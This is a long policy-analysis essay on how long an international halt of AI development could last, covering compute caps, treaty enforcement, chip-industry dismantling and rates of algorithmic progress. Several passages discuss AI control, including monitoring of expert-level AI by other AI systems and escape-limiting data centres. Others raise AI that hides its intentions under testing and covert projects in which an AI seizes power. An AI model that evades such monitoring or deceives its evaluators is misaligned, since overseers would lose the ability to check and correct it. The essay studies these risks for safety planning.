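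A single treaty thus worked properly for twelve years, which fits the estimate of about a decade well. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that its expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Restraint lasted more than fifty years because governments kept negotiating new agreements, so the record is better evidence that a particular agreement lasts about a decade than that restraint lasts only that long. An AI deal may do less well, though. Nuclear treaties left both countries with enough weapons to deter each other, so they gave up relatively little by complying. And if a nuclear treaty lapses for two years, diplomats can negotiate another, whereas two years without an AI agreement might be long enough for someone to build superintelligence.

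The deal's limits could also shift without anyone leaving it, which would be hard to recognise. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. By the time American officials raise the matter, European and American companies have copied the technique, and no president wants to threaten war over a small improvement to a chatbot. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may be making models more inclined to scheme, but by then everyone depends on it.

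*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario describes in detail how governments would see what chips are doing and how they could destroy them, but barely covers how they would decide which uses to permit. That gap makes this sort of erosion more likely, because a government that objected to something small could only complain or threaten to end the whole arrangement.

Alexander has other reasons for wanting to finish within "a decade or two". A country using the chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Like Barnett, he worries that progress will eventually put dangerous training within reach of small, easily hidden hardware. Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that AI could help with, such as engineered pandemics. He thinks this last reason alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others,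 but one of decades rather than centuries.

### Why the authors don't prefer a full shutdown

The paper also sketches a Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development altogether and ban research into better algorithms. It treats Plan S as a serious proposal but gives its main drawback as "the shutdown deal will probably break down eventually". If the deal had a 6.7% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 18% chance of lasting 25 years. The true yearly risk could be lower, because a complete ban is easier for inspectors to interpret than a moving ceiling, or higher, because a ban would give the parties none of the new wealth that Plan A would.

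If a halt is going to end, most of its value depends on how well prepared people are when it does. If researchers were no better able to control AI after a fifteen-year shutdown, people would have gained fifteen years of ordinary life, which is worth a good deal, but the race would then resume with much the same danger, perhaps with more chips in the world. The paper concludes that the time should be spent on safety research, especially research on AI close to the dangerous kind.

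They want to get close for several reasons. Safety methods may not carry over from one kind of AI to another. One author imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and expects that researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned. Amodei made a similar complaint about the pause proposals of 2023. Stronger AI could also do much of the research itself, which matters if the problem would take people hundreds or thousands of years. And two governments that can inspect each other can agree to use safer but less efficient designs. For example, they could ban models that reason in a form people can't read, and make up the lost performance with extra compute.

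During the research, the expert-level systems would run in data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. AI from other companies would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately create some untrustworthy systems to see how they behaved. Alexander says none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so development has to stop in 2035.

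One of the authors has estimated how much it matters to use the time well. He gives a 95% chance of a great future if Plan A runs for ten years and governments carry it out well, 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. The first two figures are for slowdowns that last the full ten years. If half of them failed early and left the world no better off than if nobody had tried, the chance would fall to about 58% for Plan A and 35% for the cruder version. Plan A would still be the better option, but much of its 95% depends on the deal holding.

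The argument also depends on people being able to control expert-level AI for years. One reader doubted that people would still have any real choice about handing over power after a decade alongside millions of such systems. A defender of the plan replied that governments should pause at a lower level of capability if control doesn't work at that one, and that the scenario can stretch over more years if the research takes longer than expected. But at a 6.7% risk of breakdown per year, another five years would bring a further 29% chance of breakdown.

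Getting close to dangerous AI also makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. If Plan A collapsed in 2037, both countries would already know how to build expert-level AI and would have little work left to reach dangerous AI, whereas under Plan S they would start from much weaker models. One author wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", and that a version that also dismantles the chip industry is plausibly as good or better. Which plan is safer depends on whether a few years of work with expert-level AI would reduce the danger more than the higher starting point would increase it.

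### Whether expecting the end brings it on

Governments that expect a deal to fail have reason to prepare for that, and their preparations may cause the failure. If both countries thought the halt would end in 2040, each would want to be ready in 2039 and would know that the other did too. One reader of the announcement predicted that researchers would carry on privately "in anticipation of the pause lifting", so progress would surge as soon as the pause ended.

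Another reader, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that China should sign and then cheat. The AI Futures Project had estimated a less than 10% chance that a covert project in its scenario would stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and concluded that it wouldn't be worth starting. The reader replied that China would gain even if its project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the Americans down. But China would get the same American slowdown by complying, without the risk of getting caught, so this is a good reason for China to sign but not to cheat.

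The plan's design addresses part of the broader objection. The halt has no fixed expiry date because it ends when the safety research has succeeded, and the plan gives 2040 only as a guess at when that would be. A government preparing to leave early couldn't count on keeping its new data centres, and a company that saved up discoveries would be breaking the publication rules. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one participant objected that each country would still gain power by secretly building stronger AI than the treaty allowed, however low the limit. Another replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

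However, officials who believe that such deals last about ten years will start hedging after seven or eight, even if the agreement has no expiry date. A nominally permanent ban would have the same problem if the people enforcing it privately expected it to fail, so the objection counts against Plan S at least as much as against Plan A.

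## The view that a halt could last for decades or have no end

MIRI's draft agreement has no fixed end date, and Scher and colleagues designed it for a much longer halt than the one in Plan A. They think it may have to continue for decades and would end it only when people could develop AI without risking catastrophe. Some other writers would make a halt last longer by closing or demolishing the factories that make AI chips. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that governments might never feel able to lift a ban. A few thinkers have considered an AI so powerful that it could enforce a halt for as long as its makers wanted.

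### What the decades would be for

The draft proposes a long halt mainly because nobody knows how hard it will be to make a superintelligence do what people intend. It acknowledges that a five-year pause might be much safer than the present race but might also be too short. Under an agreement built to last, governments could still end the halt early if the research went well. Even if researchers solved the technical problem quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

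Plan A tries to speed up safety research by having expert-level AI do much of it. Scher and colleagues wouldn't rely on this, because AI of roughly human ability might not solve the problem quickly, and AI that could solve it would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need AI they could already trust, or a way to get honest work from AI they didn't trust. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AI on this problem to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people who had come so close would accept it.

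If AI can't do the research, people have to, and some advocates would use a halt to make people more intelligent. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion called this the main purpose of a long halt. A scenario author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, about 45 IQ points, was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. Another participant thought that genetic engineering of embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The first children would then need about twenty years to grow up, so a halt that waited for them would have to last around forty. A halt has an even chance of lasting that long if its annual hazard is about 1.7%, roughly a quarter of the 6.7% that gives even odds of lasting ten years.

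### How the draft agreement would work

The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Developers need permission and official monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the draft forbids anything larger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that maximum. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which restricts how far developers can improve a model they already have. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run on site, and a joint technical body can pause it if the results are alarming.

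Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make up a cluster about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, which is about right for an H100, sixteen would take a week to use 10^22 FLOP and two years to use 10^24. An owner who stayed just below the size limit could therefore easily break the monitoring rule, but training a forbidden model on one such cluster would be slow.

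Officials would also have to find the chips that people already own. Some proposals leave this out because new chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total. They don't think a voluntary handover would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

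The research ban covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to train models on scattered hardware, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. It exempts narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The ban is meant to prevent sudden discoveries as much as steady progress, because a sudden discovery might give inspectors little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would therefore check that developers of permitted models used only methods from an approved list. A new method in a permitted training run would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

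### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore relies on the two powers to bring in everyone else. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and back their export controls with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all states would join.

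If a state or group still tried to build superintelligence, members could attack its facilities with cyber or military operations. Except in an emergency, they would have to exhaust other means first. They would also have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop when the project stopped. The draft permits such attacks but doesn't require any member to carry them out. Members must only assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders. If the United States and China grew tired of enforcement, the treaty could remain in effect while a country outside it overtook them both.

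A member would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that year the others could act to ensure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips. In Gan's model, a follower needs the same twelve months to catch a halted leader, so the notice period protects the others only if they remove the hardware.

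Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke their draft agreement might be able to move fast, because the draft leaves chips in existence so that people can keep using today's AI. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong inspection and a will to enforce would be enough without going that far.

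### When neither side wants to cheat

In Gan's agreement, each country would cheat if it could get away with it, so the halt lasts only as long as inspection is worthwhile. A halt lasting decades would be easier to imagine if the countries didn't want to cheat. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes such a case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose a country that rushes to superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and the risk falls to 10% if both countries go slowly. A country that expects its rival to go slowly would then have to accept an extra 40 percentage points of risk to win.

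Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country is worth 1, and a world led by the rival is worth x. If a slow transition leads to something halfway between the last two, going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + x)/2 and rushing is worth 0.5. Going slowly is then better whenever x is more than about 0.11. So a government would keep the halt even without inspectors if it thought a world led by its rival would be at least a ninth as good as one led by itself.

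A halt this long depends on governments continuing to believe in the danger. If a government decided that rushing carried only a 20% risk, with the other numbers unchanged, it would keep the halt only if it thought the rival-led world was at least 78% as good as its own. Carlsmith warns that governments may misjudge the risks, and that a government that doesn't think the danger is real may rush whatever the others do. Successful safety research could also weaken the halt. After twenty years of progress, a government might reasonably believe that rushing had become much safer, and be tempted to rush before the work was finished.

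### Freezing the supply of chips

Barnett and colleagues argue that a moratorium on making AI chips could by itself delay dangerous AI by decades, because the world may not yet have enough chips to build it. If progress in the next few years depends on having many more chips, governments can prevent that progress by closing the dozens of advanced factories that make them. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology needed to do this as ready, but they rate the built-in hardware features for tracking chips, which many other plans call for, as not yet having a working prototype.

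They don't calculate the length of the delay, but we can work out what "decades" would require. Suppose dangerous AI needs 100 times more compute than developers have when chip production stops. The stock of chips can't grow, so only better methods can close the gap. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would close it in about four years. The delay would reach decades only if research into methods also slowed down a lot. The table shows how many years the delay would last at different research speeds. At half speed, for example, a threefold improvement takes two years.

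| Progress in methods | 10 times too little compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Half that speed | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| A fifth | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| A tenth | 21 | 42 | 63 |

Research would probably slow down, because developers discover many methods by running large experiments. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion reckoned that about 90% of progress in methods depends on compute or scale. That progress wouldn't stop entirely, since researchers could still experiment on existing chips. If it did, the bottom row of the table would apply, and the halt could last for decades with any of the three gaps. But progress at a fifth of its old speed doesn't seem absurd, and at that speed the halt could last about twenty years if the gap were a hundredfold.

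The table also shows why Barnett and colleagues insist on acting soon. Each tenfold increase in the world's compute before the moratorium moves the answer one column to the left, which shortens the delay by about ten years at a fifth of the old speed. They expected a tenfold increase between 2025 and 2027, so a moratorium that would have lasted two decades if it began in 2025 might last only one if governments waited until 2027.

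A contributor to the scenario who works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, gave a similar figure in the same discussion. He suggested letting research into methods continue but slowing it by tightly restricting the supply of compute. He thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years "in many" possible worlds, though this was an informal judgement in a comment and he showed no working. With a hundredfold gap, gaining that much time would require progress in methods to slow to 14–28% of the threefold rate. The policy is strictly a slowdown rather than a halt, because developers could keep building more capable models for as long as their chips allowed.

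### Dismantling the industry

A moratorium leaves the chip factories standing, so a government that changed its mind could restart them. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed that China, the United States and American allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories, the machines inside them, and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that their know-how was lost. The participant guessed that if the deal then failed, countries going at full speed would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again.

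The idea predates the current debate about AI. Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that regulating chip factories worldwide could delay the emulation of human brains on computers, because the factories are expensive and vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists. The chip industry is still concentrated. According to *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, using lenses from the German company Zeiss.

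No single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips. The essay argues that only the company as a whole can do it, and that this is why Chinese espionage has failed to copy its methods. This is also the best evidence that rebuilding would take ten years or more, since scattering the staff would destroy shared knowledge that stolen documents couldn't replace. But the people rebuilding would know that the machines could work, and many of the old engineers would still be alive. If the halt collapsed soon after the demolition, 10 to 20 years is a plausible guess for rebuilding, but nobody has tested it.

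If rebuilding took a long time, it would matter less how long the agreement lasted. If a deal had an even chance of lasting 10 years and rebuilding took another 10 to 20, there would be an even chance of delaying dangerous AI by 20 to 30 years. Diplomats could also use the rebuilding time to repair the deal. If they succeeded half the time, the median time before a collapse that nobody repaired would be about 20 years, and the total delay would be 30 to 40 years. These estimates ignore covert projects and progress in methods, and the higher one also assumes that governments would be willing to demolish the half-built factories again.

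Plan A has no such reserve of time. It relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, because a country that still had its chip factories could quickly rebuild. Its rival would have to destroy those too, along with the factories and robots of an economy that AI had made far more productive, and a few days' hesitation might be fatal. Governments that demolished the chip industry in advance would have to do much of this destruction in peacetime, but slowly and by agreement.

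A scenario author who was open to dismantling replied that it would give a covert project more power. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips matter little because everyone else has so many. Without an AI industry, they could be the largest stock anywhere. The author imagined negotiations over how to restart AI development safely still going on in 2040, while a secret project improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold. The project might then be a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years later. The author wasn't sure how likely this was.

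The participant who proposed demolition was less worried, thinking that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories probably wouldn't want a secret project and would be ready to bomb anyone who started one. The participant put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70%. Chips may also mostly break after about five years of use, so a stock hidden in 2030 would be largely gone by 2040 if the project ran it constantly. Even a successful project would have a clever AI in a world with few robots or data centres for it to take over. The AI would have to build them, and other countries would probably notice.

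The two sides disagree partly about what a covert project needs. If an AI could win from a small hidden site, a small hidden stock of chips would be enough, and dismantling would make that stock more valuable by removing the competition. If the AI needed factories and an army of robots, a dismantled world would be safer than the rich one under Plan A. In either case, hidden chips would probably end a dismantled world's halt sooner than open rebuilding would.

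The proposal's cost may prevent anyone from trying it. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* would have governments buy out the companies and pay people a premium to hand in their chips. The proposal's advocate in the discussion guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling the industry. The essay's author thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in a decade, but concedes that dismantling works less well the longer governments wait, as chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread.

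### A ban that nobody dares to lift

These plans all try to sustain a halt against people who want to end it, but in the 2023 debate Matthew Barnett worried that a halt could last too long. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that governments would impose restrictions with no fixed end that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. A government could pass an indefinite ban, or it could gradually end up with one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. In the United States, building nuclear power stations remained legal, but regulation became so strict that capacity hardly grew after 1990.

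He expected an AI pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. Many people fear an AI that behaves well under examination while hiding its intentions, and passing more tests wouldn't rule this out. He doubted that developers could meet a demand for proof within decades, or perhaps centuries, unless researchers found a much better way to see what a model was really doing. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would have no incentive to relax the demand.

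MIRI's draft requires a long record of solved problems and broad agreement among researchers. A public statement in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. Neither standard requires a mathematical proof. But Soares and others at MIRI expect the problem to be extremely hard, so a consensus might take so long that people living under the ban would see no difference from one that required proof.

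The draft's voting rules would also make a joint restart difficult. The United States and China would both have to agree to any fundamental change, so either could keep the ban in force by refusing. But either could leave after a year's notice, so the veto would prolong the halt only if the side that wanted to end it did not want this enough to withdraw.

Fear of the compute overhang could also keep a ban in place. Matthew Barnett argued that governments would hesitate to lift a ban because they would foresee a sudden jump in capability, and that the jump would grow the longer they waited. But the accumulated chips that made governments afraid to lift the ban would also make breaking it more rewarding, so his argument better explains why a ban might remain law than why anyone would keep obeying it. The argument is also weaker if governments have stopped chip production, because far fewer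 chips would accumulate.

His historical evidence is mixed. He lists several moratoria that ended quickly, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on American funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These cases show that a temporary ban can stay temporary even when the subject frightens people.

Matthew Barnett doubted that anyone could enforce an indefinite pause for more than a few decades without something close to a global police state. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised it tenfold, about a decade of ordinary progress would bring it back down. He also thought, based on one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which is the limit in MIRI's draft. If he was right, someone could one day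 train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, so the technical body would have to keep lowering it.

He quoted a sketch by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of how far such surveillance might go. In it, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. MIRI's proposals might avoid much of this by restricting chip research and either monitoring or closing chip factories, since the price of computing falls only if somebody keeps making better chips. Research into AI methods would be harder to stop, because small groups can do it with modest equipment and stopping them means watching what people write and discuss.

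### Enforcement by a superior AI

A powerful enough AI could monitor a halt itself and leave no rival able to resist it. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the most important features of its territory. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. If it imposed a halt, no rival state could catch up or cheat on a treaty. People could still run covert projects within its territory, but they would be breaking its laws.

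Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has discussed how one developer might use AI to stop all the others. He uses the term "pivotal act" for an action like this that decisively improves the world's chances. His usual example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy every graphics processor in the world, the chips developers use to train models. He offers it to illustrate the power required, not as a plan. He also argues that nobody has found a pivotal act weak enough to be safe. An AI that could destroy the world's chips could do many other things, so its makers would have to trust it with dangerous abilities before the halt began.

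Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to the whole approach in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a company planning to force its will on the world would give other companies and governments good reason to fear it, and they might attack or race to build their own AI first. The plan would also damage trust inside the company, because its staff would be working on something close to a coup. If a company did have an AI that could safely police the world's hardware, he saw no need for the company to act alone, since it could help governments and other institutions do the job openly.

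His objections are more about how such a halt would start than how long it would last. A company that succeeded would face no rivals strong enough to end the halt. But the attempt could easily fail, and the years before it would be unusually dangerous because everyone would be racing to finish first. Since most of the risk comes before the halt starts, even one that might last for centuries is worth much less than its length suggests.

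### Institutions that don't decay

Even a world government wouldn't normally last for ever, because people die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret the rules they inherit. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask how long an institution could pursue one set of goals. They argue that institutions run by AI with at least human ability in every relevant kind of work wouldn't have to change in these ways.

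They argue that because people can copy digital information exactly, an institution could store the AI systems that understood its original goals, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to repair any damage. If later officials disagreed about what a rule meant, they could consult a fresh copy of the system that first interpreted it. AI staff wouldn't grow old, and the institution could use earlier versions to replace any whose goals had drifted. The authors think the institution could probably last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it also held enough economic and military power to defeat every challenger.

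An institution with an even chance of surviving a million years would have an annual risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million. No human government has come anywhere near this, so experience with treaties and states can't support the estimate, which relies instead on an engineering argument about copying and error correction. That argument is fairly strong for preserving information but weaker for how the institution would use it, because a perfectly preserved system could still misjudge circumstances its designers didn't foresee. Copying and error correction would also preserve any mistakes in the original rules, and nobody outside the institution would have the power to change them.

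### The enforcer has to be trustworthy first

An AI that enforced a halt for centuries would have to do what its makers intended for all that time, with nobody able to overrule it. The main reason for a halt is that nobody knows how to build such an AI. A government that used a less reliable AI would be entrusting the halt to the kind of system it was trying to prevent. Once it had a reliable one, it would no longer need a halt to gain time for safety research.

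A government that knows how to build a trustworthy AI might still keep the halt in place for fear that others would build untrustworthy ones. The halt would then be a permanent ban on rivals instead of a period of preparation, and the AI enforcing it would be exempt. Scher and colleagues fear that one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. Carlsmith, who also worries about central control, doubts that a world authority would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI.

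An AI enforcer also brings the risk forward. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it doesn't do what its makers intended. A halt run by people, with a 1% chance of failing each year, would take about 22 years to reach the same cumulative chance of failure. If the people fail, the race resumes and governments may be able to negotiate again, whereas an AI enforcer that fails already has the power to stop anyone from correcting it. So for a halt of a few decades, people and inspectors may be the safer choice unless developers are extremely sure of their AI, which Matthew Barnett thought they might never be.

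Weaker AI could help enforce a halt without ruling anyone. It might search satellite images for hidden factories or check what monitored chips were doing, leaving people to decide how to respond. Barnett and colleagues include automated auditors among their possible tools, but say the technology is far from ready. An auditor that could only raise an alarm would need much less trust than an AI that commanded an army, and several governments could each use their own. Such auditors would make inspections more reliable, but the halt would still last only as long as those governments wanted it.

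Under Plan A, AI takes control only after people have finished the safety research, which reverses the order of a pivotal act. AI enforcement could then last indefinitely, but it wouldn't be available before the handover. If the research took forty years, governments would have to maintain the halt for that long with treaties, inspectors and control of chips.

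## How fast the compute needed falls and the stock of chips grows

Chips are the part of AI development that governments can control best, but developers need fewer of them each year to get the same result. A compute cap that prevents dangerous models when governments adopt it may therefore allow them some years later. The delay depends on how fast methods improve, and the main published estimates differ by a factor of twenty. It also depends on whether that pace would continue once a halt had ended the largest experiments.

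### Measuring the improvement

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of performance and record how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes an early attempt by Hernandez and Brown, who re-implemented 15 popular open-source models in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, or falling about 1.7-fold a year.

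The apparent contribution of better methods depends heavily on the performance level chosen. They seem to have contributed little to reaching an easy level, because more compute would soon have brought the early models up to it anyway. They seem to have contributed nearly everything to reaching a hard level, because an early model might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to get there.

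*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a single level by fitting one formula to many models. It starts from a scaling law, which relates a model's average error in predicting text, L, to its number of weights, N, and the amount of training data, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants. The study then treats better methods as if they made the model and the data larger than they really are:

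N_eff = N e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a year later a developer can reach the same error with e^(g+h) times less compute. For pre-training between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed fell about threefold a year.

Other figures are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

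More recent work gives higher and less certain numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability, so it can compare models that were tested on different tasks. To check the results of their statistical model, the researchers looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The savings ran from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The researchers considered this method quite unreliable, and it can go badly wrong when models come out close together. A fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would work out to a saving of 5^12, or more than 200-million-fold, a year.

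MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that capability with the least compute.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers an earlier period and only pre-training. MIRI's includes post-training, which developers have greatly improved since 2023, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer. Some of that gain may come from using more compute each time the model runs, which doesn't appear in the training total. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on the tests, or trained them on data that contained the answers. Either would make progress look faster than it was. Because of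 problems like these, one commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high, but accepted that they didn't affect a separate analysis based on pre-training. The companies with the most advanced models rarely publish how much compute they used, and the post says this missing data probably makes its estimate too low.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. An annual factor between three and ten seems the most reasonable for recent years, but a cautious government could not rule out 60.

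### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much compute as the cap allows. If the requirement falls a-fold each year, anyone can train the model without exceeding the cap after

t = ln(1000)/ln(a) years

An evader who ignores the cap may reach that point sooner. Suppose the evader starts with a hidden cluster that can do exactly as much as the cap allows, and the cluster's computing power grows b-fold each year. The time in years is then ln(1000)/(ln(a) + ln(b)). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, so b is about 1.3 for a project that regularly replaces its chips on a fixed budget. A project that also adds chips might double its computing power each year, which would make b equal to 2.

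| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the cap fails | Years for an evader growing 1.3-fold | Years for an evader that doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 3-fold, slowed to a tenth | 63 | 19 | 8.6 |

The bottom row assumes that a ban on research cuts the logarithmic rate of improvement to a tenth, so a threefold improvement takes ten years. The cap then lasts 63 years against people who obey it, but only 19 against an evader who buys better chips as they come out. A ban on research therefore loses most of its value if the chip industry carries on as before. Holding the evader's hardware constant also adds only six months or a year to the cap if methods improve sixfold a year.

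The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. If progress is threefold a year and the true factor is 100, the cap would fail about two years earlier. An error in the rate of progress can matter much more, because the cap would outlast a president's term at threefold a year, but at 60-fold it would fail before negotiators could agree on a new cap.

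A cap on compute still gains time even if it doesn't slow research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate would be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030. If methods also improve threefold a year, a thousandfold gap would close in about 2.6 years without a cap and 6.3 years with one. If methods improve 60-fold a year, the cap would extend the time only from 1.2 years to 1.7, because better methods would then account for most of the progress.

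### Why the cap has to keep falling

To preserve the original margin, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. MIRI's draft requires no permission below that level. The same drop would take two and a half years at sixfold a year, and about thirteen months at 60-fold.

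A single H100 could perform 10^22 FLOP in about four months, so inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would be looking for very small projects. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s for unmonitored clusters would therefore have to fall along with the cap, until officials were trying to account for individual chips.

*Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, notes that officials can monitor training runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than all those above 10^20. Even a fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as the world's supply of compute grows, unless monitoring also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors should either start by monitoring a large share of the world's compute or keep expanding their coverage.

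Each reduction would also start a new political argument. A cap that at first stops only a few giant companies would later stop universities and small businesses from doing work that was legal the year before. Officials would have to justify these restrictions with estimates that differ twentyfold, while the models people were using stayed the same. The parties to MIRI's draft can change its thresholds after it takes effect, but they might not agree to do so every year.

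The margin also shrinks before the cap begins. Scher and colleagues expect methods and data to improve while governments negotiate, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when an agreement takes effect might be much more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today.

### Whether methods would keep improving during a halt

All these rates come from years when developers were rapidly adding compute. Some evidence suggests that the added compute caused much of the progress in methods. If so, the past rate would not continue under a halt.

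*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to work out where earlier gains came from. The earlier estimate for language models implies that better methods cut the compute needed about 22,000-fold over a decade. But the innovations that the researchers could measure at small scale explained a gain of no more than about 76-fold. Most of the difference came from the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper uses as a typical budget for 2023, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave a further 3.7-fold reduction, and everything else together gave 2.6-fold. The total reduction was about 3,360-fold, and the transformer accounted for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale.

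Developers limited to a fixed amount of compute wouldn't get the part of such gains that comes from scaling up. They would also have to wait for another discovery as large as the transformer. A 3,360-fold improvement over ten years averages 2.25-fold a year. Without the transformer, the average would have been only about 1.25-fold, and at that rate a cap with a thousandfold margin would last about 31 years. But the calculation is extrapolated from smaller experiments and covers only pre-training, so it is weak evidence about the more recent gains from post-training.

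Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the effect of compute on research directly. They assume that methods improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

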